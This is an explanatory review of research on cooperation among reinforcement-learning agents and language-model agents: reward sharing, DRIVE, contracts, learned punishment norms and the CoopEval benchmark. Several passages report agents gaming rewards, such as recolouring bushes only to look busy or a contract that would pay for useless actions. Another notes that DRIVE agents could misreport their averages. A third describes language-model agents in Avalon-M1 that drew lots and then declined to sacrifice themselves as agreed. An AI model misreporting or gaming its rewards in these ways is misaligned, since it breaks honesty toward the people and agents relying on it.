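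Agents may also be unwilling to reveal their rewards. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) gives the example of households on an electricity grid, whose rewards depend on their comfort, finances and daily routines. In the paper's method, agents send one another suggestions about how to act instead of revealing their rewards. This method performed about as well as methods that share value estimates or policies. But the suggestions work because each agent's training objective includes them, so a household's agent still has to be designed to take its neighbours' wishes into account.

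### Incentives that adjust when rewards change

Reward transfers of a fixed size can stop working when the game's own rewards grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. In an earlier method called MATE, agents reward each other with tokens, which must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile in this game. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the game is strategically the same, but the token must be worth at least 10.

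Their own method, DRIVE, does not fix the size of the transfer. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward, and both sides adjust the rewards they learn from by this difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, a persistent lone defector sends 0, and its partner, whose average is −3, replies with −3. The defector then learns from a reward of −3 and its partner from 0, which effectively swaps their payoffs. Two cooperators still get −1 each, so cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does.

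Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and in an apple-harvesting game with 12. With constant rewards, MATE and DRIVE did about equally well in the coin and apple games. The researchers then made rewards grow steadily, jump in steps, shrink or oscillate. DRIVE kept agents cooperating through all four changes, apart from brief dips when the oscillation brought rewards close to zero. MATE kept them cooperating only in the apple game with steadily growing rewards.

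None of these games has a public good that an agent must work to supply, and the method might produce odd results in one that does. If two agents in a river-cleaning game swapped rewards, the cleaner would be rewarded for the apples its partner collects, and the harvester would receive nothing because the cleaner collects none. Both agents might then prefer to clean.

DRIVE also depends on honest reports. An agent that understates its average looks exploited, which raises its own adjusted reward and lowers its neighbour's. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

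### Paying for contributions by contract

A contract pays for particular actions instead of sharing all rewards. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a version in which one agent proposes payments that depend on the state of the environment and on what everyone does. The payments add up to zero, so they only move reward between agents. If every agent accepts, the payments happen automatically from then on; otherwise, play continues without them. Agents under a contract can still choose any action, but they cannot avoid the payments.

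When the 24 agents have reached G = 80, the supplier of the next unit needs 0.22 to break even. If the other 23 pay 0.01 each, the supplier comes out 0.01 ahead and the others gain 0.19 each. At G = 98, the supplier's shortfall is 0.40, and payments of 0.0175 each would still cover it while being less than the 0.02 each payer gains. Voluntary gifts do not produce these payments, because once an agent has supplied the unit, the others gain nothing by paying for it.

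Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can support the best joint outcome in any Markov game if agents can observe everything and have enough contracts to choose from. Their proof uses a contract that fines an agent for any departure from the best joint policy. The fine is as large as the most the agent could earn in the whole game, so no agent gains by departing.

The agent that proposes this contract can charge the others for accepting it, up to the point where they are no better off than without it. In the token game, each player would end with 10 without the contract and 20 if everyone contributed. The proposer can demand 10 from each of the other four and finish with 60, while they finish with 10. The group gets the largest possible total, but one player takes the entire gain. Limiting such payments would be fairer but might rule out some contracts that the best outcome requires.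 If several agents propose contracts in turn instead, the outcome may no longer be the best for the group.

Christoffersen and colleagues go further and claim that every subgame-perfect equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium from every state onwards) is best for the group. This claim fails because a contract needs everybody's acceptance. If two agents both reject every contract, neither can change anything by accepting alone, so universal rejection is also an equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that this bad equilibrium remains in their own contract experiments with language models. Agents that explore may escape it fairly easily, since accepting a good contract never leaves them worse off.

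The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per setting. In the public goods game, each unit an agent invested returned 1.2 units to the group, divided equally. A contract charged agents a chosen amount for each unit they withheld. With eight agents, an invested unit returns 0.15 to its investor, so the charge has to exceed 0.85 to make investing better for the agent than withholding. Agents with contracts earned far more in total than agents that learned separately or could only give gifts.

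In Cleanup, a contract gave an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it removed and split the deduction among the other agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly with four or eight agents, probably because a good contract looks worthless until the agents have learned how to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent most of the training teaching agents to act under randomly chosen contracts. They then froze that behaviour and let the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. Groups trained this way got more reward than groups that learned separately, and more than a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. The controller had to search a much larger set of joint actions, so beating it does not prove that the agents had found the best possible policy.

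The researchers had to design the available contracts by hand, and they knew in advance that removing waste was the behaviour to pay for. A poorly chosen contract could reward useless behaviour. In the berry field, for instance, a contract that paid for every bush turned yellow would reward two agents for repeatedly changing the same bush to red and back. Whoever enforces the contract also has to know who did what. Agents with a small field of view cannot see this themselves, so they would need a reliable shared record.

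An agreement without enforcement can fail just when somebody has to make a large sacrifice. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to work in teams on a collective reward and tested them in games at several points in training. In one game, eight agents shared a limited supply of breathing gas, and two had to leave, apparently to die, for the other six to survive. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs at earlier points in training, but too few did in two of the 30 runs at the last point. In those two runs, the agents had drawn lots, but most of those drawn declined to go and nobody took their place.

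### Agents that learn what their group punishes

Punishment lowers the reward for free-riding, but only if agents direct it at free-riders. In Köster and colleagues' berry field, agents also zapped rivals to get at berries, and they settled on one colour more thoroughly without the zapping beam.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried to direct this punishment by giving each agent a second neural network, which learned from a public record of who had zapped whom. From what its agent could see, the network predicted whether the group would zap the other agent in view. The agent then received a bonus for zapping when the network predicted punishment and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not. Nobody told the agents which behaviour was wrong, but if they happened to punish one kind slightly more often early in training, the bonus encouraged them all to punish it.

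In these environments, an agent's colour indicated its behaviour. An agent took on the colour of the last berry it had planted and might turn grey after eating, so grey agents were usually free riders. In an early version, agents wasted effort recolouring bushes just to avoid looking like free riders, which shows that a penalty for appearing idle can produce activity that contributes nothing. The researchers solved this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

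Over 20 runs in the berry field, the dominant colour's average share in the second half of an episode rose above 50%, and agents earned more even after accounting for the harm from punishment. Total zapping barely changed, so the improvement must have come from changes in whom they zapped and when. In some runs the field became mostly blue, although half the agents preferred red and half green. Even a mostly blue field was probably better than having no norm. If ripening is proportional to a colour's share and everybody eats equally, an all-blue field gives the group two thirds as much reward as an all-red one, but 2.25 times as much as an even mix.

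The 50% figure is not comparable with the 0.58 that Köster and colleagues measured. Vinitsky's field had 384 plants and 16 agents with conflicting tastes. It had three colours, so the dominant share started near a third instead of a fifth. Ripening also rose in proportion to a colour's share instead of accelerating, and the agents' own colours showed what they had been doing. The relevant comparison is with agents in the same field that lacked the norm-learning network, and those agents did worse.

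Agents also did better than the baseline across ten runs of a version of Cleanup with two pollutants. Apples were supposed to grow only if agents concentrated on removing one pollutant, so the agents had to agree on which one and get enough of the group to remove it. (The printed growth formula must contain an error, because it gives almost the same growth rate whatever the balance of pollutants.) When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, they still beat the baseline but did worse than with the public record. In the main experiments, the researchers froze the network early. When it kept learning throughout training, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. The fall may have happened because successful punishment makes the bad behaviour rare, so the network gets too few examples and stops recognising what the group disapproved of.

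### Punishing is a public good too

Suppose four players in the token game contribute everything and the fifth keeps its tokens, ending with 26 while the others have 16. Each contributor can then pay 1 token to take 2 from the free rider. If all four do so, the free rider ends with 18, less than the 20 it would have earned by contributing. But each of the four ends with 15, and any of them could keep 16 by leaving the punishment to the others. If one of them does this, the free rider ends with 20 and no longer has a reason to contribute.

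Punishment creates a second-order free-rider problem. Everybody benefits when it leads a free rider to contribute, but only those who punish give up reward to do it. If the game repeats and the threat works, each contributor gets 20 per round instead of 16, so the group easily gains more than the punishers lost, but each contributor would still prefer that somebody else make the threat. Punishing those who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level, because those who do it also give up reward.

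If a threat of punishment works perfectly, nobody has to carry it out. Contributors that would never punish then earn as much as those that would, so the group may not notice that its threat has become empty. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models this with three types of player: free riders, contributors, and contributors that also give up some of their own payoff to fine free riders. It examines whether the problem eases when the return on contributions depends on how common each type is.

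Vinitsky's agents avoid the problem because their designers reward them for punishing. In the berry field, the bonus for a justified zap was 0.2, and a berry was worth 1 or 2. If half the field has one colour, an average agent can harvest only about 0.012 of reward per step, so one justified zap is worth about 16 steps of eating. The designers added this motive to the game's own rewards, as with guilt and concern for reputation in the river-cleaning experiments. An owner who cared only about berries would remove the bonus and leave the punishing to other people's agents.

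Language models may need less help to cooperate. Zarov and colleagues also tested their agents in a public goods game, with and without a chance to punish each other after each round. Without punishment, average contributions were 49% of the endowment early in training, peaked at 81%, dropped to 31% and then recovered to between 50% and 53%. With punishment, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Training on a collective reward did not produce a lasting willingness to contribute on its own. However, all the agents shared the same weights, so the result may not hold for agents from different developers.

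### Comparing mechanisms among language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of encouraging cooperation among six language models from 2024 and 2025. The models played four games, including a three-player public goods game in which each contribution returned half its value to every player. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times.

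Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see a partner's recent history. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party with a publicly known plan, for example to contribute for everyone if all of them delegated and for nobody otherwise. Under this plan, a player that refuses to delegate loses the others' contributions, so it has to weigh the cost of contributing against the benefit of everyone's contributions. Under contracts, players could agree to binding payments. For mediation and contracts, every model made a proposal, and the players voted on which to use.

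| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | Share after better-earning models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own history | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, this switching eliminated the few cooperative players. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminated models that often made mistakes, such as GPT-4o. The near-perfect scores therefore reflect which models would survive, not that any of the six learned to cooperate better.

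In 94% of cases, the contracts that the models proposed for the public goods game would have made contributing at least as good for a player as holding back, whatever the other players did. One good proposal was often enough, because the group could adopt it even if the other proposals were poor.

Reputation worked poorly partly because of a second-order problem, in which a player that refuses to help a known free rider looks like a free rider to anyone who sees only its latest action. Knowing whom it refused should help others tell the difference, but the models cooperated less when they had this information. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so they hardly used reputation to reward good behaviour.

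The ranking might change if enforcement required resources. The researchers' software made every contract payment and carried out every mediator's plan. Punishment was not an option. Repetition only requires that players meet again and remember what happened, so it may be the most practical of these mechanisms when agents have different owners and no authority governs them.
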